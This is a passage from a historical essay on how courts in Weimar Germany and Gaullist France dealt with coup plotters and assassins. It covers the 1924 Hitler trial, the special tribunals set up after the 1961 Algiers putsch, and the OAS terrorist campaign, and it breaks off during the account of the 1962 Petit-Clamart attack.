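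Sympathy was one reason, and Fiedler gives another that would have mattered even to a republican minister. The army was paying O.C. to smuggle and hide weapons in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Defence lawyers hinted that a full trial would expose this to the French, who had occupied the Ruhr in 1923. The defendants could therefore blackmail the state, and the court heard much of the case in closed session.

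Judges used the law's clauses against murder conspiracies only once, in 1925, against a communist group known as the Cheka. They also came to treat almost any work for the Communist Party as preparation for treason. By 1925 the Social Democrats were demanding the abolition of the special court they had helped to create, and it closed in 1927. The law itself lapsed two years later. Jasper (1960) records that its renewal failed on 28 June 1929 because it lacked a two-thirds majority, which delighted Nazis, nationalists and communists. The replacement law of March 1930, printed in *Gesetz zum Schutze der Republik* (1931), set a minimum sentence of three months in prison for joining a group that planned to kill.

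### The putsch and trial in Munich

Adolf Hitler led the National Socialists, a small party in Munich, and some of Ehrhardt's officers had worked for him. Under an agreement Hitler and Ehrhardt made in the autumn of 1921, O.C. officers trained the party's new "gymnastics and sports section", which became the SA, its paramilitary force. This is the most direct link between the Kapp Putsch and the Nazi movement, because men who should have been investigated for that putsch were training recruits for the next attempt to overthrow the republic.

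By the autumn of 1923 hyperinflation had destroyed the currency, and several groups were planning to march on Berlin. Members of the Black Reichswehr, the army's illegal reserve, intended to occupy the capital. Sauer, a historian of these units, judges that this would have been much bigger than the Kapp Putsch. In Munich, Gustav von Kahr, who held emergency powers in Bavaria, discussed a national dictatorship with General Otto von Lossow and the head of the state police, Hans von Seisser.

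On the evening of 8 November Hitler and armed followers broke into a political meeting in the Bürgerbräukeller, a beer hall. He declared the national government deposed and pressed Kahr, Lossow and Seisser into joining him. They abandoned him during the night. The next day he marched into the city centre with Ludendorff and their followers, hoping soldiers and the public would join them, but the police opened fire. Thirteen putschists, four policemen and a bystander died, according to the jurist Arnd Koch in *Anmerkungen zum Hitler-Prozess (1924)*.

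The case belonged in Leipzig, because the law of 1922 had given the State Court jurisdiction over high treason. *The Defendants in the Hitler-Ludendorff Trial (April 1, 1924)*, from German History in Documents and Images, recounts that the national government wanted to hold the trial there. Bavaria, however, insisted on trying the men itself and won. It had refused to enforce the 1922 law from the start, arguing that policing was a matter for the states. It also had something to hide, since a court in Leipzig might have asked what Kahr, Lossow and Seisser had been planning before Hitler interrupted them.

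Hitler and his co-defendants came before a Bavarian People's Court, one of the special courts that had tried the Munich revolutionaries of 1919. These courts had passed about 31,000 judgments, and this trial was their last. Their summary procedure had made them severe towards the left, but in 1924 the lack of an appeal protected the defendants, because no higher court could correct a lenient verdict.

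The trial of Hitler and nine others ran from 26 February to 1 April 1924. Georg Neithardt, the presiding judge, let Hitler talk at length about world politics and the supposed betrayal of the army in 1918. Neithardt intervened when Hitler accused President Ebert of treason but otherwise seldom interrupted, and when Hitler grew too loud, he genially asked him to speak more quietly. Jagow had told his judges in 1921 that they could not convict him. Hitler made the same argument in his closing speech, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces, telling the court that the goddess of history would smile and tear up its verdict.

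The prosecutor helped Hitler by praising his war record and "German" convictions and calling him a highly gifted man who had earned a respected place in public life. The judges agreed that the accused had acted from a purely patriotic spirit and the noblest selfless will. They sentenced Hitler to five years of fortress detention, the same minimum sentence Jagow had received, and fined him 200 gold marks. They also recommended releasing him on probation after six months.

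The court acquitted Ludendorff, although the Dutch chronicle *Mild vonnis voor Hitler* notes that seriously incriminating material had come out during the trial. He had now taken part in two attempts to overthrow the republic, and no court had punished him for either. Pöhner, the police chief who had obtained passports for Erzberger's killers, was also on trial in Munich and told the court that high treason had been his business for five years.

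Hitler was still an Austrian citizen, so the law of 1922 required the court to deport him. This was the one thing he asked the judges not to do. They did not deport him, saying that the clause could not be meant for a man who thought and felt as German as he did and had served in the German army for more than four years. Alexander zu Dohna, a leading scholar of criminal law, wrote at the time that the decision was no longer justice but arbitrary rule.

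Koch agrees that the court broke a binding rule on deportation, and he calls the promise of early release a grave mistake, since Hitler showed no remorse and was likely to offend again. But he rejects another common criticism, that Hitler could not lawfully receive probation because he was already on probation when he committed the crime. Koch says the historians who argue this confuse a suspended sentence, which German law introduced for adults only in 1953, with the release of a prisoner for the rest of his term.

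At Landsberg prison, Hitler and his companions had their own wing, with individual cells and a shared room where they could receive visitors unsupervised. Hitler wrote most of the first volume of *Mein Kampf* there. A plan to free him on 1 October failed. German History in Documents and Images' *Putschteilnehmer in der Festung Landsberg (1924)* dates his release to 20 December 1924. He had served less than nine months since the verdict.

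### Amnesties for almost everyone

In 1925 the Reichstag passed a general amnesty for treason and other political crimes committed between 9 November 1918 and 1 December 1924. Time magazine reported one exception, for the assassins of cabinet members. The amnesty settled the remaining Kapp cases, including those against the leaders whom the 1920 law had excluded. Those amnestied did not have to admit guilt or give evidence.

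The assassins also soon received clemency. Paul von Hindenburg, the wartime field marshal who succeeded Ebert as president in 1925, freed both of Scheidemann's attackers by decree in September 1927, less than five years into their ten-year sentences. Techow benefited from an amnesty in July 1928. He and Hustert later held senior posts in the Berlin SA. Once in power, the Nazis cleared Erzberger's killers in March 1933. That July, Ehrhardt attended the unveiling of a memorial to Kern and Fischer.

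### Did leniency destroy the republic?

Many historians have given the courts a large share of the blame for the republic's collapse. Karl Dietrich Bracher, a leading scholar of the subject, held that the judiciary had contributed substantially to it. Dirk Blasius, whom Fiedler cites with approval, wrote that the republic had passed laws against its enemies but that the judges then abandoned it. Bavaria's justice minister took a similar view in Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Protokoll eines Justizversagens* (2024), saying that the courts had failed in their duty to stop Hitler.

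Koch makes the strongest claim, arguing that if the Munich court had put Hitler in a penitentiary for many years or for life, the Holocaust and the Second World War would very probably not have happened. But he leaves open whether the sweeping accusations against the republic's judges are fair.

The plotters' careers support this side's argument about incapacitation. Ehrhardt escaped arrest in 1920 and built O.C. Ludendorff escaped charges in 1921 and marched with Hitler in 1923. Hitler's case is stronger evidence because his imprisonment briefly worked. While he was in Landsberg, his banned party broke into quarrelling groups, and after his release he refounded it and brought the factions under his control. Because the party depended so heavily on him, it was unusually vulnerable to his serving a long sentence.

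The trial also made Hitler known throughout Germany, but fame did not bring lasting support. A list combining Nazis and other radical nationalists won 6.5% of the vote in May 1924 and only 3% in December. In 1928, more than three years after his release from prison, Hitler's party won 2.6%.

Germany had no major putsch in the years after 1924, although the courts had just shown that failed plotters could expect only a few comfortable months in prison. This suggests that leniency did not mainly work by inviting new coups. In the simple model of deterrence, punishment stayed light while the chance of success fell. The Bavarian police had fired on the marchers, and the army had not joined them. A new currency ended the inflation, and foreign loans helped the economy to recover. Hitler decided to seek power through elections, probably more because of the gunfire in Munich than because of his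 sentence. In 1930 he swore before the Reichsgericht that his party would use only legal means.

The murders of ministers also stopped after the summer of 1922. Punishment may be the reason, since the police hunted down Rathenau's killers within weeks and the court sentenced Techow to 15 years in a penitentiary. The murders may equally have stopped because the provocation strategy had failed. Workers answered Rathenau's murder with huge demonstrations in defence of the republic rather than the rising that O.C. needed.

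The republic's last government with a parliamentary majority fell in March 1930 in a dispute over unemployment insurance. The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, governed mainly through President Hindenburg's emergency decrees. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 in the September 1930 election. By early 1932 six million Germans were registered as unemployed, and that July the Nazis won 37% of the vote. Their share fell to 33% in November. In January 1933 the former chancellor Franz von Papen persuaded Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor in a cabinet made up mostly of conservatives. Papen expected to control the cabinet.

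The American historian Henry Ashby Turner, in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), argued that this outcome was avoidable even then, because the Nazis were losing votes and money and Hitler owed his appointment to the intrigues and misjudgments of a few men around the president. Bracher, though harsh on the judges, also placed the decisive breakdown in the years of presidential government after 1930. On this account, the courts weakened the republic but did not determine how it ended. They were about as lenient in 1928, when the Nazis were a fringe party, as in 1932, when they were the largest, so the depression better explains the party's growth.

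The 1924 verdict may still have done harm, since without Hitler the slump might have helped a different and less capable leader. But it is hard to say which decision would have removed him. If he had served five years from April 1924 without parole, he would still have been free by the spring of 1929, before his electoral breakthrough, although he would have lost the years in which he rebuilt the party. Deportation might have kept him away for longer, but Austria refused to take him back when the Bavarian authorities raised the matter in 1924. A life sentence, the case Koch has in mind, was legally possible, but it would have had to survive the amnesty of 1925 and then a president who released Scheidemann's attackers halfway through their terms. Even with a stricter court, keeping Hitler in prison until 1933 would have depended on later governments, parliaments and presidents.

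## France 1960–1963: special courts for the Algiers putsch

President Charles de Gaulle owed his return to power in 1958 to a military revolt. In 1961, he faced a rebellion by some of the officers who had helped him.

### Two revolts that went almost unpunished

France had ruled Algeria since the 1830s, and by the 1950s about a million Europeans lived there among some nine million Muslims. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began a war of independence in November 1954. On 13 May 1958 settlers who feared that Paris would negotiate with the FLN stormed the main government building in Algiers, and the army sided with them. Paratroopers took Corsica, and officers planned to land troops near Paris. Parliament gave way on 1 June and made de Gaulle prime minister. He then introduced a new constitution that ended the Fourth Republic and made the presidency much stronger.

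No court tried the rebels of 13 May 1958. Two of them, General Raoul Salan, then commander of the army in Algeria, and the air force general Edmond Jouhaud, went on to lead the putsch of 1961. *Soutenir le contingent* (1961), published in Tribune socialiste, the weekly of a small left-wing party, blamed the putsch on years of impunity, including that of the 1958 rebels, which had encouraged soldiers of every rank to think themselves above the law.

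De Gaulle disappointed the settlers in September 1959 by promising Algerians a vote on their own future. The following January he recalled General Jacques Massu, a hero to the settlers, for criticising this policy in a German newspaper. On 24 January 1960 the café owner Joseph Ortiz and the student leaders Pierre Lagaillarde and Jean-Jacques Susini brought their followers into the centre of Algiers, where they put up barricades. Haberbusch (2021) recounts in *Le drame d'Alger* that 1,074 riot gendarmes advanced on the crowd with unloaded weapons and came under fire for 37 minutes. Fourteen gendarmes and eight demonstrators died. Two parachute regiments that were supposed to advance at the same time arrived late, to cheers from the crowd.

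The government sent the organisers to the regular military court in Paris. The International Commission of Jurists, a Geneva body that campaigns for the rule of law, traced the legal background in *Las jurisdicciones de excepción en Francia* (1963). Military courts had gained wide powers over state security during the war, mainly to use against Algerian nationalists, and the government now used them against Europeans.

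The "barricades trial" lasted from 3 November 1960 to 2 March 1961. The police did not start examining the scene until nine days after the shooting and could not identify the gunmen. Defence lawyers used this lack of evidence to blame the gendarmes, and Haberbusch, himself a gendarmerie officer, traces several lasting myths about the shooting to those lawyers. But weak evidence only partly explains how the court treated the defendants, because nobody seriously doubted who had organised the revolt. According to TIME's *FRANCE*, the military judges released Lagaillarde during the trial, in open defiance of de Gaulle's known wishes, and released the other defendants soon afterwards. Lagaillarde, Susini and a third man fled to Spain in December.

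Tribune socialiste (1961) reported that the prosecutor wanted death for Ortiz and hard labour for another fugitive, but light sentences for some of the remaining accused and what amounted to acquittal for others. The judges were even more lenient. TIME reported that they acquitted 13 of the accused and convicted six, and that all six had already escaped. Ortiz was sentenced to death and Lagaillarde to ten years.

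The putsch began seven weeks later. The acquittals may have made its leaders more confident, but their more pressing motive was that voters had approved self-determination for Algeria in January 1961 and de Gaulle was preparing to negotiate with the FLN. Releasing the defendants before the verdict did clearer harm. On 11 February 1961, almost three weeks before the trial ended, Lagaillarde and Susini founded the Organisation armée secrète (OAS) in Madrid, an underground group that used terrorism to try to keep Algeria French. Even a severe verdict in March would have come too late to stop them.

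### Emergency powers under Article 16

On the night of 21 April 1961 the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment, a Foreign Legion unit, seized Algiers for Jouhaud and two other retired generals, Maurice Challe and André Zeller. Salan joined them from Spain. Challe had commanded all French forces in Algeria until the previous year and expected the army to follow him, but most commanders hesitated. On 23 April de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and ordered the nation to use every means to stop the generals. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, and many refused to obey officers who backed the putsch, which collapsed on 25 April. Challe surrendered, and Zeller gave himself up on 6 May, but Salan and Jouhaud went into hiding and took over the OAS.

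De Gaulle had meanwhile invoked Article 16 of the constitution, which lets the president take whatever measures an emergency requires. The president may invoke it only if there is a grave and immediate threat to the republic's institutions or the nation's independence, territory or international commitments, and the constitutional authorities can no longer function normally. He must first consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council, a body of nine appointed members created by the 1958 constitution. While he holds these powers, parliament meets automatically and he cannot dissolve the National Assembly.

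The Constitutional Council agreed on 23 April that both conditions were met. It reasoned that the rebels had usurped the powers of parliament and government, had locked up a minister and the highest civil and military officials in Algeria, and openly meant to take power in the whole country. Chevallier (1962) noticed in *L'article 16 de la Constitution française* that the Council had relaxed the second condition. The constitution requires an interruption in the regular working of the authorities, but the Council found only that they could not work regularly. This mattered because the government and parliament in Paris were still functioning.

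The Council's opinion did not bind the president, who decided for himself how far his powers went and when to give them up. Chevallier accepted this because, in his reading, the constitution makes the president its guardian and therefore judge in his own cause, so the whole structure depends on one man's integrity.

De Gaulle issued 16 general decisions under Article 16. Those of 24 April extended the state of emergency, widened the power to intern suspects, tripled the normal limit on police custody to 15 days and made it easier to dismiss rebellious soldiers and officials. Later ones created two courts, banned publications that supported subversion and allowed a purge of the army and the police. He kept the powers until 29 September, five months after the four-day putsch. That month 72 deputies tried to bring a motion of censure against the government. The Constitutional Council said it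 had no authority to rule on whether they could, and the Assembly's president then rejected the motion because parliament was not in an ordinary session. The continuing danger from the OAS does not explain the delay well, because de Gaulle gave up the powers while its campaign was still growing.

### The High Military Tribunal

De Gaulle created the High Military Tribunal on 27 April, after the putsch had collapsed, so he did not need it to defeat the rebels. He also did not need Article 16 to create it, since parliament had opened its spring session two days earlier and could have passed a law.

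The government appointed the tribunal's nine members by decree. A senior judge presided. The other eight were two generals who each headed a national order of merit, a member of the Council of State (France's highest administrative court), two appeal court judges and three more officers. INA's *Banc titre inculpés et tribunal*, a catalogue entry for film of the first trial, names Maurice Patin as president and General Georges Catroux among the judges. Catroux had a personal history with the cause on trial, since rioting settlers in Algiers had forced the government to drop him as its minister for Algeria in February 1956.

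*Las jurisdicciones de excepción en Francia* describes a procedure that departed from ordinary French law at nearly every stage. In an ordinary serious case, an independent investigating judge gathers the evidence, and the defence can appeal against the judge's decisions. At the tribunal, prosecutors investigated cases themselves, or skipped the investigation if they thought the police had established the facts. They also issued arrest warrants and decided whether to release suspects before trial. An ordinary criminal court of three judges and nine jurors needed eight votes out of twelve to convict, but the tribunal needed only a bare majority. Those convicted could not appeal to any other court.

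A second court, the Military Tribunal, followed on 3 May for less prominent defendants. Each of its chambers had two professional judges and three officers, and it used the same shortened procedure. Unlike the men tried by the first court, who were at most risk of execution, its defendants could appeal on points of law to the Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted harsher punishment for the generals. Tribune socialiste's *C'est une vraie Justice qu'il aurait fallu* (1961), published two days before the first trial, demanded severe punishment but argued that a republic should use the courts it already had. It objected that the government had set up the tribunal after the crime and had hand-picked judges for particular defendants. It found only one French precedent, the court that Marshal Pétain created at Riom, under the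 wartime Vichy regime, to try his political opponents. Patin also sat on the Constitutional Council, which according to the paper had approved the use of Article 16 and then the tribunal itself. Defendants could challenge a judge for bias, but the paper considered this worthless without a right of appeal. It predicted that these flaws would allow the generals' supporters to present them as martyrs.

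The paper was less persuasive on the alternatives to a special court. The regular military court had just acquitted every defendant present at the barricades trial, and the paper itself noted that the court's rules would have given a seat on the bench to Marshal Alphonse Juin, who was born in Algeria and opposed de Gaulle's policy there. In an ordinary criminal court, jurors would have decided the verdict, and the OAS could have threatened them. The paper was stronger on the constitution. The drafters of the 1958 constitution ignored advice to have a permanent High Court try plots against the state, as the Fourth Republic had done. With such a court in place, de Gaulle would not have had to create one. The paper suggested that mentioning such plots seemed tactless in a regime born of the Algiers revolt of 13 May 1958.

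### The judgments of 1961

Challe and Zeller stood trial from 29 to 31 May. According to *Le procès du commandant de Saint Marc* (Zeller and Dard, 2021), the justice minister, Edmond Michelet, had instructed the prosecutor to seek the death penalty. Bernard Zeller, one of the book's editors, is General Zeller's son. The judges, all chosen by the government, found extenuating circumstances and sentenced each man to 15 years.

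On 5 June the tribunal tried Major Hélie Denoix de Saint Marc, who had led the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment into Algiers. He had fought in the Resistance and survived a German concentration camp. He told the judges that a nation can ask a soldier to die, since that is his trade, but not to cheat or break his word. He was referring to France's promises to the Algerians who had fought on its side. The tribunal sentenced him to ten years in prison.

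Saint Marc's case does not fit well with theories in which officers calculate the odds. *LIVRE : Le procès du commandant de Saint Marc*, a review of the trial record on the military history site Theatrum Belli, describes him as having no part in the planning. A few days before the putsch, he had assured a colonel that his regiment would stay within the law. His commanding officer then went on leave, Challe appealed to him in person, and he had very little time to answer. Major Morin, a friend with an almost identical career and the same convictions, testified for him in court. Morin was in mainland France on the night of the putsch, and nobody had asked him to rebel. The review is sympathetic to Saint Marc, but the comparison suggests that the choice of commanders and the timing of their leave can matter as much as what officers expect a court to do.

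EHRI's *Mai*, a catalogue entry for an archive file on the trials, lists 15 men whom the tribunal tried in person between 29 May and 5 July. Most hearings took a single day. Sentences varied widely. General Pierre-Marie Bigot of the air force received 15 years, the same as Challe, and General Michel Gouraud received seven. General Gustave Mentré, who denied having supported the putsch, received a five-year suspended sentence.

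On 11 July the tribunal tried Salan, Jouhaud, General Paul Gardy and five colonels in their absence and sentenced all eight to death. A fugitive convicted in his absence could claim a new trial on his return, as Papers Past's *Revolt by Settlers* noted of Ortiz and Lagaillarde. Fugitives also had some reason to surrender, since Challe had done so and kept his life, but none of the eight gave himself up that summer.

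Tribune socialiste complained that the trials were hasty. Zeller had announced that he would name nobody, and the paper wanted investigators to search the generals' bank accounts for their financial backers before any trial began. The Leipzig prosecutors had chosen not to pursue the network behind the Kapp Putsch, but with a trial opening five weeks after the coup, French investigators could miss such a network for lack of time.

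### The purge of the army

The government started dismissing officers during the putsch. A decree in the official gazette of 24 April removed generals and senior officers from the army, and the government dismissed more generals on 5 May. By then seven generals were in prison or under arrest, according to Tribune socialiste. Histories of the putsch usually give totals of about 220 officers relieved of command and 114 tried.

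Two decisions of 7 June took the purge further. One allowed the government to put soldiers on special leave or strike them off. The other allowed it to promote men who had served only half the usual time in their rank, so it could fill the gaps with officers it trusted. A similar rule for police officials, initially set for three months, ran until the end of the year. Pressure on officers to leave continued well into the 1960s.

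Pierre Messmer, the minister for the armies, also broke up whole units. He told the colonel of the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment, who had hurried back from leave, that all the regiment's officers were prisoners awaiting trial. The colonel could take one lieutenant for each company to lead the men back to the Legion's base at Sidi Bel Abbès, where the regiment would cease to exist. The government also dissolved the 14th and 18th parachute regiments.

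The French purge was far more thorough than the German purge of 1920. De Gaulle could go further because most of the army had stayed loyal or at least had not joined the revolt, so he, unlike Ebert, did not need the rebel units. The purge also took away the regiments that new plotters would have needed, which prison sentences for individuals could not do.

However, Tribune socialiste pointed out a drawback to dismissal by decree. Military tradition allowed for a ceremony of degradation, in which a convicted officer lost his rank in front of the assembled troops. The paper thought this disgrace would have discouraged imitators more than years in prison. But de Gaulle had already stripped Challe and Zeller of their rank, so no court could order the ceremony.

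The government did not always reward its defenders, either. The same issue of the paper described a young soldier who had urged his superiors to take a firm stand against the putsch. The army jailed him, then posted him to the Sahara, and moved several of his comrades to harsh combat units. The paper was hostile to de Gaulle and did not name the men, so the story is hard to check. If it is true, it gave conscripts a reason not to speak out against another putsch.

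The right-wing deputy Jean-Baptiste Biaggi told the Assemblée nationale that a detestable purge had driven out some of the most brilliant officers. He said that for six months every serving officer he met had spoken of bitterness, discouragement and often anger. Biaggi campaigned for French Algeria, but a purge that goes too far can indeed demoralise the officers who remain and create enemies among those who leave. In 1961 some of the dismissed men joined the OAS.

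### Salan's life sentence and the end of the tribunal

French police captured Jouhaud in Oran in March 1962, a week after the government and the FLN agreed a ceasefire at Évian. On 13 April the High Military Tribunal sentenced him to death. A week later the police caught Salan, the head of the OAS and Jouhaud's superior, in Algiers. Nearly everyone expected him to be sentenced to death too, but on 23 May the tribunal found extenuating circumstances and sentenced him to life in prison.

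De Gaulle abolished the tribunal three days later. According to the International Commission of Jurists, it was no secret that he did so because he considered the verdict too lenient. This damaged the special courts more than anything in their procedure had. Until then, the tribunal's defenders could answer critics that it was independent, since it had refused to order the executions the government wanted. The abolition showed every later judge that an unwelcome verdict might lead to the court being abolished.

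The tribunal sentenced Jouhaud to death but spared the life of his chief, Raoul Salan. De Gaulle hesitated for months before commuting Jouhaud's sentence in November.

### The Canal ruling

An ordinance of 1 June 1962 set up a replacement, the Military Court of Justice. The court had no professional judge. A general presided over four other soldiers, and the prosecutors were also officers. Nobody could appeal its decisions, and a separate ordinance barred requests to reopen a case. The first president, General Edgard de Larminat, a Free French veteran, killed himself on 1 July before he had tried anyone.

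The court soon condemned Lieutenant Roger Degueldre, who had run the OAS's assassination squads, and a firing squad shot him on 6 July. Three days later, the OAS member André Canal and two other prisoners asked the Council of State (Conseil d'État) to strike down the ordinance that had created the court. Canal later received a death sentence.

Earlier that year, the Council of State had refused to review the Military Tribunal of 1961. It held that de Gaulle had created that court using his legislative power under Article 16, and an administrative court cannot overrule legislation. Article 16 was no longer in force when the new court was created, so that court rested on a law, approved by referendum in April 1962, that let the president issue ordinances to carry out the Évian agreements.

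On 19 October 1962 the Council of State annulled the ordinance that had created the special court. It held that the referendum had only allowed the president to use his ordinary rule-making power on subjects that normally belong to parliament, and had not made him a legislator. His ordinances were therefore administrative acts, which the Council could review. He could create a special court by ordinance for crimes connected with Algeria, but it could restrict the essential rights of the defence only as far as the Évian agreements made this indispensable. The Council found that the government had not shown that the agreements required a court with this procedure and no appeal of any kind.

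The High Military Tribunal had also denied defendants any appeal, yet its judgments stood after the ruling because de Gaulle had created it under Article 16. The two courts' legal standing differed because of the source of the president's authority, not how fairly they treated defendants.

Degueldre had already been executed by the time of the ruling, but de Gaulle commuted Canal's sentence to imprisonment. At the government's request, parliament then passed a law, dated 15 January 1963, that retroactively validated the annulled ordinance and everything the Military Court of Justice had done under it.

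### The State Security Court and the trial of Bastien-Thiry

The same law established a permanent special court, the State Security Court. Three professional judges and two senior officers heard each case. The government appointed them to two-year terms, consulting the judiciary's own council on the professional judges. Independent investigating judges once again prepared the cases, and a convicted person could appeal to the Court of Cassation. The police could still hold a suspect for up to ten days, compared with two under ordinary law. The International Commission of Jurists considered the new system a serious attempt to return to normal justice and hoped France could soon do without special courts. Parliament did not abolish the State Security Court until 1981.

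Lieutenant-Colonel Jean Bastien-Thiry, an air force engineer, led the attempt to assassinate de Gaulle at Petit-Clamart, outside Paris, on 22 August 1962. In January 1963 de Gaulle sent him and 13 others to the Military Court of Justice, which the Council of State had found illegal three months before. Most observers had assumed that parliament had validated only the court's past decisions and that the court would hear no more cases.

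The trial opened on 28 January. Under the new law, the Military Court of Justice had to close once the State Security Court started work in late February, before the trial would be over. The government therefore introduced another bill, reproduced in Sénat (1963), that let the old courts finish any case they had already begun to hear, so that the five soldiers already judging the trial could reach a verdict. A joint committee of the two houses failed to agree on the bill. In a letter of 18 February, printed in the debates of the Assemblée nationale (1963), the government asked deputies to consider it again the next morning, and they passed it in time.

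On 4 March the court sentenced six of the accused to death, three of them in their absence, and eight to prison. De Gaulle commuted the sentences of two of the three condemned men in custody. A firing squad shot the third, Bastien-Thiry, on 11 March.

### How much speed, and at what price

The four special courts differed mainly in who judged and whether anyone could appeal.

| Court | In operation | Judges | Appeal |
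|---|---|---|---|
| High Military Tribunal | April 1961 – May 1962 | Nine judges, officials and generals | None |
| Military Tribunal | May 1961 – February 1963 | Two professional judges and three officers per chamber | Court of Cassation |
| Military Court of Justice | June 1962 – March 1963 | Five soldiers | None |
| State Security Court | February 1963 – 1981 | Three professional judges and two officers | Court of Cassation |

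The special courts dealt with the most prominent defendants much faster than courts had in earlier cases. Challe and Zeller were sentenced within six weeks of their putsch, while the barricades trial ended 13 months after the revolt and the Leipzig trial of the Kapp putschists ended 21 months after theirs. Cases against less prominent defendants moved more slowly, and about 350 were still waiting when the State Security Court took over in 1963.

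Punishment also became much more certain. In March 1961 an officer who stayed for his trial could reasonably expect fellow soldiers to acquit him, but by July he could not. This was probably due more to the change of judges than to the special procedure, because the regular military judges had sympathised with the men at the barricades. A permanent High Court set up before any rebellion might have made punishment just as certain, without the accusation that de Gaulle had picked the judges for the occasion.

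The ban on appeals is the hardest feature to defend. The Military Tribunal allowed appeals throughout the worst of the OAS campaign, and the government did not claim that they had seriously hampered the tribunal's work. An appeal to the Court of Cassation concerns only points of law, so it would have delayed the outcome by weeks or months and seldom freed a guilty man.

The government gained little by reviving the court, as Bastien-Thiry's case shows. He did not deny organising the attack, and the State Security Court would very likely have convicted him, although its three professional judges might have stopped short of a death sentence. Instead he was executed under a sentence from a court that the Council of State had annulled and parliament had twice acted to save. The International Commission of Jurists, which had no sympathy for the OAS and accepted that France needed exceptional courts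 in 1961, called the court's revival an affront to the accepted principles of criminal procedure, which gave his admirers a criticism from outside their own movement to cite.

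## France 1961–1982: OAS terrorism and the return of the generals

France punished the Algiers putschists faster and more widely than Germany had punished Kapp's followers. Over the next 14 months the OAS killed about 2,000 people. Its campaign had begun before the putsch and was growing before any court had tried a general, which suggests that the severity of the punishments did not provoke the violence.

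### Bombs before verdicts

On 25 January 1961 settler militants stabbed Pierre Popie, a liberal lawyer, to death in his office in Algiers. Lagaillarde and Susini founded the OAS in Madrid two and a half weeks later, and its leaflets soon reached Algiers. On 31 March a bomb killed Camille Blanc, the mayor of Évian, where France and the FLN were about to negotiate. The generals seized Algiers three weeks later, on the night of 21 April.

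OAS attacks multiplied within weeks of the failed putsch. Marxists Internet Archive's *History Archive*, a day-by-day chronology of the war, records 19 OAS bombs in Algiers on 19 May, ten days before Challe and Zeller went on trial. On 31 May, the day the tribunal sentenced them, an OAS squad killed Roger Gavoury, a police commissioner leading the fight against the organisation in Algiers.

The putsch changed the OAS mainly by giving it experienced commanders. Salan became its head and Jouhaud took charge in Oran, where General Paul Gardy later replaced him. Colonel Yves Godard, who had run security in Algiers earlier in the war, designed the OAS's structure. Deserters from the paratroops and the Foreign Legion joined its assassination squads, although the squads' leader, Lieutenant Degueldre, had gone underground before the putsch.

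These officers never fully controlled the organisation. In mainland France, anyone who wanted to fight for French Algeria could adopt its name. *L'échec du réseau Résurrection-Patrie, l'histoire sociale d'un réseau métropolitain de l'OAS* (Duclos 2024) uses police and court files to reconstruct one such group in the south-west. Bernard Lefèvre, an activist from Algiers, and Marcel Bouyer founded it during the putsch, hoping to spread the rising to the mainland, and began using the OAS name in June. Bouyer had been the second man in the Poujade movement, a tax revolt of small shopkeepers in the 1950s. Most of those later tried with them were former Poujadists rather than soldiers, and Bouyer did not want to get rid of de Gaulle only to put Salan in his place. Salan's aide admitted that the leaders sometimes wished they knew what was going on in the OAS.

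The OAS recruited some of its bombers casually. In February 1962 four men bombed the building where André Malraux, the minister of culture, lived in the Paris suburb of Boulogne-Billancourt. The explosion badly injured a small girl, Delphine Renard. According to Historia (1996), two of the bombers were brothers from mainland France, a medical student and an employee of a small firm. They had met a 22-year-old OAS student at a public meeting and had already carried out about ten attacks on his instructions.

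### How many people the OAS killed

The historian Rémi Kauffer estimated that the OAS killed between 1,700 and 2,000 people in Algeria, and the journalist Paul Henissart cited an unofficial figure of 2,200. The encyclopedia article *Organisation armée secrète* puts the total at more than 2,000. Most of the dead were Algerian Muslims. In mainland France, the usual figures are about 70 dead and 400 injured. Counts put the number of explosions in Algeria at around 12,000, but many were small charges that damaged shops, cars and front doors.

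Estimates of OAS violence differ partly because the FLN was also killing people in the same streets. Éduscol, the French education ministry's site for teachers, reports that the American consul counted 801 attacks by all sides in Algeria in January 1962, with 555 deaths. The pace rose again in the first half of February, while Jouhaud and Salan were still at large.

After the Évian ceasefire of 19 March 1962, the OAS attacked French soldiers as well as Muslim civilians. Its leaders hoped the FLN would retaliate and force the army to abandon the truce. On 2 May a car bomb at the Algiers docks killed 62 people, most of them labourers waiting for work. The FLN mostly kept to the ceasefire, and the army did not change sides.

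### How the OAS collapsed

On the mainland, the police destroyed Bouyer's network with the help of one frightened informant. In August 1961 they arrested two young sergeants after a bomb attack on an electricity pylon near the Spanish border. The investigation led them to Paul Vidart d'Egurbide, a butcher who passed letters between Bouyer and OAS exiles in Spain. After three days in custody, he offered to tell everything in return for his release. According to Duclos, the head of the criminal police consulted two ministries and the prime minister's office, and accepted the offer that evening. Vidart named at least 25 people, including the minor helpers, who had fixed addresses and were easy to find.

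The investigating judge then refused to release him, because the government's promise did not bind an independent judge. Vidart never gave evidence again. The state got most of what it wanted from him, but the next suspect had good reason to ask for a judge's promise before talking. In January 1962 the police arrested Bouyer and seized his papers, and in March they used the papers to arrest the rest of the network.

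Meanwhile, the OAS was losing public support in mainland France. The day after the Malraux bombing, demonstrators marched against the OAS in Paris. Police charged them near the Charonne metro station, and nine people died. Éduscol estimates that half a million people attended the funerals, though much of the anger was directed at the police.

In Algeria, a special police team used informers to work its way up the OAS. Between 25 March and 20 April 1962 the authorities caught Jouhaud, Degueldre and Salan. The OAS also endangered its own supporters. On 23 March its gunmen killed conscripts in Bab el-Oued, a European working-class district of Algiers, and the army surrounded the district. Three days later the OAS called on other Europeans to march there. Soldiers fired on them in the rue d'Isly and killed about 50 people.

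The settlers had been hiding the OAS's men and funding it, some willingly and others under threat. The OAS tried to stop them from leaving, but hundreds of thousands crossed to France that spring and summer. On 17 June Susini agreed a truce with the FLN in Algiers, and Algeria became independent at the beginning of July. The OAS had lost the territory it wanted to keep French and the population that had hidden its men.

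### The ambush at Petit-Clamart

On the evening of 22 August 1962, de Gaulle was travelling by car to an airfield outside Paris with his wife and son-in-law. At Petit-Clamart, about a dozen men were waiting in parked vehicles with automatic weapons. Their leader, Lieutenant-Colonel Bastien-Thiry, was to signal the car's approach by waving a newspaper, but in the fading light the gunmen saw him late. They fired well over a hundred rounds. About fourteen hit the car and some burst its tyres, but the driver kept going and nobody inside was hurt.

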